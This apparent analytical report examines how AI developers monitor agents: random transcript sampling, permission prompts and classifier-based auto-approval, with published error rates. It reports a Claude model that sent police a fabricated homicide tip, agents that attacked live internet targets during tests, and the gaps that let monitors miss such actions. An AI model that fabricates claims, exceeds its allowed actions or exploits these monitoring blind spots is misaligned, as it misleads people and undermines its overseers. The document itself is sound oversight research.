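The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

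Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and disclosed it on 9 October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the company nor the police had known about the tip until September. The police system had marked it as spam, so no detective followed it up. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

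The delay could have happened because the monitor never scored the run or because it scored the run too low. A low score would be understandable, since nothing in the run looked like hacking and a monitor that compared the model's actions with its instructions might have found no clear violation. But a person reading the transcript would probably have stopped at the words "unsolved homicide".

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is sensible because it removes the chance of harm to outsiders while the company measures how much its monitors miss.

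### What random human reading would add

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have reported that people read a random sample of the transcripts its monitors cleared. Anthropic's 0.02% sample of all traffic comes closest, but a monitor screens it first, and people see only what that monitor and the next stage escalate. The 30 transcripts from the contractor platform were chosen at random from those that had already scored high.

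A random sample would be a poor way to find the rarest incidents. Six of the 141,006 test runs in the July search contained an intrusion. The search found all six in a day, while staff reading 50 randomly chosen runs a week for a year would have had about a 10% chance of opening at least one of them.

People also couldn't measure the rate of most serious misbehaviour by reading a small random sample of responses. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings on its earlier model *Mythos Preview*, says monitoring flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. Even at exactly 0.01%, a reader would need about 30,000 random responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, which would take more than 11 years at 50 a week. At 0.0002%, the reader would need about 1.5 million. The true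 rates could be higher, since these figures count only what the monitors flagged, but nobody could establish that by reading a few hundred responses.

Reading transcripts at random is much more useful for finding the faults that allow rare harm than for finding the harm itself. An intrusion may happen once in tens of thousands of runs, but the open internet connection that makes it possible may affect every run of a test. If 1% of a developer's transcripts came from tests with an unintended connection, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A reader who knew the test was supposed to be offline could spot the problem before any model attacked anyone.

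The sample also works better if staff draw a few transcripts from every test or project rather than from one large pool, because misbehaviour often clusters. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets on the live internet. A reviewer who read 30 of those runs at random would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, but would almost certainly have found none of them by reading 30 transcripts drawn from millions of unrelated ones.

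The transcripts that the first stage flagged and the second stage discarded are another good place to look. In the earlier example, these included 60 harmful transcripts and 18,400 harmless ones. If staff used 10 of their 50 weekly readings for random checks of this group, they would read 520 of these transcripts in a year and have about an 80% chance of finding at least one harmful one. Finding one would show that the second stage was discarding correct flags, but not exactly how many.

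This would take away a fifth of the time that staff spend on the most suspicious transcripts. A developer that has only just found several serious incidents might reasonably refuse and hire more readers instead. To use less staff time, a developer could have a different model read a large random sample, and have people read a small random part of that sample regardless of the model's output. The model can cover enough transcripts to find fairly rare problems, and the human readers can check whether it misses things that people notice.

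Human verdicts on these transcripts would need checking too. The Mythos 5 run contained 1,881 actions, and a tired reader could easily skip the few that mattered or accept the model's explanation of them. Developers could test readers by planting edited transcripts of real intrusions in the random sample. They already have such transcripts, including one that a monitor misjudged.

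## AI agents: which actions are put to a person for approval

Someone who reads an agent's transcript learns about a deleted database only after it's gone, so coding agents also have a check before each command runs. Software decides whether to run the command, block it or ask the user. Commands with low risk scores run immediately without asking anyone, so a person can review them only afterwards.

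### Asking before every step

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked its user by default before running most commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by the time of its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes the high approval rates to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

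If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence of how well people catch dangerous requests. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is broadly consistent with the low-prevalence effect. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so people guarding their own files may do better.

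Many users had stopped reviewing each action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and nearly half of command-line users had written standing approvals, most of them broad enough to allow almost any command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some were watching the work rather than approving each step. Watching can catch an agent heading the wrong way, but it's too slow to stop a deletion that takes a second.

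### How auto mode sorts actions

In *auto mode*, a second AI model, the *classifier*, takes over most approvals from the user. Anthropic now makes it the usual starting mode on every plan. An action goes through these steps:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a question to the user.
2. Reading files and editing most files inside the project need no further check.
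3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user decides.

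A blocked action therefore usually goes back to the agent, and no person reviews it.

By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data outside the project. It allows the agent to make read-only web requests and install software the project already lists. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete copies of code on a shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

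The classifier's input includes the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' output. This prevents the error made by the transcript monitor that relied on Claude Mythos 5's account of events. However, the classifier can't detect whether the agent looked up or made up the name of a job it tries to cancel. Anthropic got worse results when it included the explanations and output.

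### What the error rates are based on

Anthropic published these figures when it introduced auto mode.

| Test | Actions | Error rate, first stage alone | Error rate, both stages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked, from staff's real use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from real sessions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

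The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 21 but causes more than half of the misses on real actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

The 17% is about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 also exclude any dangerous action that both employees and later reviews missed.

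Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

An independent test in April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced much worse results. It used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Of the 253 agent actions that changed something, 93 were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. Among the other 160, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. With the file edits included, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the unusual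 tasks, which is reasonable, but vague instructions are fairly common in real work.

### A million actions

Suppose an organisation's agents attempt 1,000,000 actions of the kind that auto mode sends to its classifier, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. The 1,000 is an assumption, and changing it would change every row of this table in proportion.

| Arrangement and source of the rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that run |
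|---|---:|---:|
| No check | 0% | 1,000 |
| Routine human approval, tester experiment | 13.6% | 864 |
| Auto mode, same commands as the testers | 89% | 110 |
| Auto mode, Anthropic's 52 real actions | 83% | 170 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks | 30% | 703 |

Because the sample is small, the 170 could be from about 90 to 300. Auto mode would also block about 4,000 harmless actions, and the agent would have to try again after each one.

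The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, because testers and auto mode judged the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Auto mode missed 116, so having testers review everything it allowed would have caught about 5% of its misses.

Auto mode is very probably safer for someone who approves requests without reading them or has turned them off. The case is weaker for someone who reads every request, because the experiment used obviously dangerous commands and nobody has reported how well people judge the ambiguous ones that auto mode handles worst. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers and advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. But reviewing a million requests at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours.

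Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wanted more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

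As with transcripts, random checks would find a miss much sooner if they were drawn only from actions that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared. At the published rates, about 2,300 such checks would give a 95% chance of finding a miss, compared with about 18,000 checks drawn from all allowed actions.

### Three questions in 10,000 actions

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on containment. It works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit project files and run commands but by default can't use the network. When it needs to do something outside, a second agent reviews the request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the results with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

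| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, users would have faced 720 questions instead of three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, although Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases.

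The sandbox limits the damage from the 9,280 unreviewed actions, but an agent can still ruin the project files it's allowed to edit. OpenAI's documentation confirms that the reviewer doesn't run on routine actions inside the sandbox. Partly for this reason, Trębacz and colleagues say the system shouldn't count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, says its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, compared with about 1% for Codex. These rates don't show which system is safer, because the two review different selections of actions and neither rate measures how many dangerous actions got through.

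### Low-scoring steps that add up to harm

An agent short of disk space might delete an old backup, which does no harm while the main database is intact. An hour later it might rebuild the main database, which would be a reasonable risk if the backup still existed. Each step could score low by itself, but together they can destroy the data.

*PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, notes that existing checks typically judge each decision independently and so have difficulty with risk that builds up across decisions. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) adds that a harmful aim may become apparent only over a whole series of plausible requests and actions. One remedy is to give the classifier the history of the session. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's earlier messages and most earlier commands, but the software condenses this history in long sessions, and Anthropic warns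 that this can remove an instruction such as "don't push". The company recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

Small risks also add up when the steps are unrelated. If the cutoff is a 1% chance of harm and an agent takes 100 steps with a 0.5% chance each, no step goes to a person, yet the chance that at least one does harm is about 39%. A developer could keep a running total of the risk for the task and ask the user for approval when it passes a limit. That would require calibrated probabilities, which a yes-or-no classifier doesn't provide.

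### Harm that later review can't repair

An agent can't take back a password it has sent to a stranger, whereas a tax agency can reopen a return it wrongly accepted. *StepSafe* (2026) argues that a monitor therefore has to learn both which steps are unsafe and the last step at which intervening still prevents harm. A monitor can't learn this from most training data, because the labels show only whether the whole task ended safely.

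Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system that showed an agent what each command had changed and let it reverse the changes. In 102 tasks where a tool unexpectedly deleted or overwrote files, the system cut the share ending in harm from 72% to 35%. In 682 more varied tasks, some involving leaked credentials, 21% ended in harm with the system, about the same as the 20% with no check.

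Auto mode did somewhat better on the varied tasks, at 15%, but harm still occurred in 63% of the tasks with destructive tools. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so these aren't error rates for Anthropic's product. Any check that reads only the command would have the same underlying problem, because a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project can delete source code in another.

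The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment with no network access. Another model then reads a short report of the effects and decides whether to keep or discard them. With Caper, harm fell to 7% of the varied tasks and 8% of the tasks with destructive tools. It blocked only 1% of the harmless versions of the destructive-tool tasks. The approach is promising for preventing damage to files. It is less useful for emails and payments, because a trial run can show that the agent tried to contact someone but not what would have happened next.

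### Rules that override the score

A developer can also require a person's approval for certain kinds of action, whatever their risk score. Irreversible actions are the obvious choice, and they may be rare enough for people to review them all. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a million actions would produce 8,000 approval requests, which would take about 67 hours to answer at 30 seconds each. A user whose agent took 1,000 actions a day would get eight requests a day.

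Asking users fewer questions won't be enough if they still approve without reading. Even early in a session, the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. Each question should include what the user could lose, and an irreversible action should still need the classifier's approval as well as the user's. People seem to engage more when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than danger.

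Claude Code already has some rules of this kind. For example, users can require it to ask before every push to a shared repository. If the agent tries to delete the user's home folder or another critical location, Anthropic by default doesn't let the classifier decide. In a terminal, the software refuses the deletion if the user doesn't respond within two minutes. That is much safer than Facebook's default, where a report that nobody reads closes after 48 hours and the post stays up.

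However, a fixed rule that covers every push will mostly interrupt harmless work. Rules that depend on a command's wording can miss dangerous commands, so Anthropic also recommends operating-system limits on what the agent can reach.

### Blocking an action and alerting a person

After the intrusions during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a stricter real-time classifier for test environments, although a later replay showed that auto-mode classifiers would have blocked two of the three intrusions. The new classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing or escaping its environment, or has unexpectedly gained internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it.

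Ending the task at the first flag would be impractical in everyday coding. With auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate, a session of 200 harmless actions would have about a 55% chance of being ended by a false alarm. Losing a test run this way matters much less.

Anthropic hasn't published the new classifier's error rates, but staff could estimate its miss rate by planting escape attempts in a sealed copy of the test environment.
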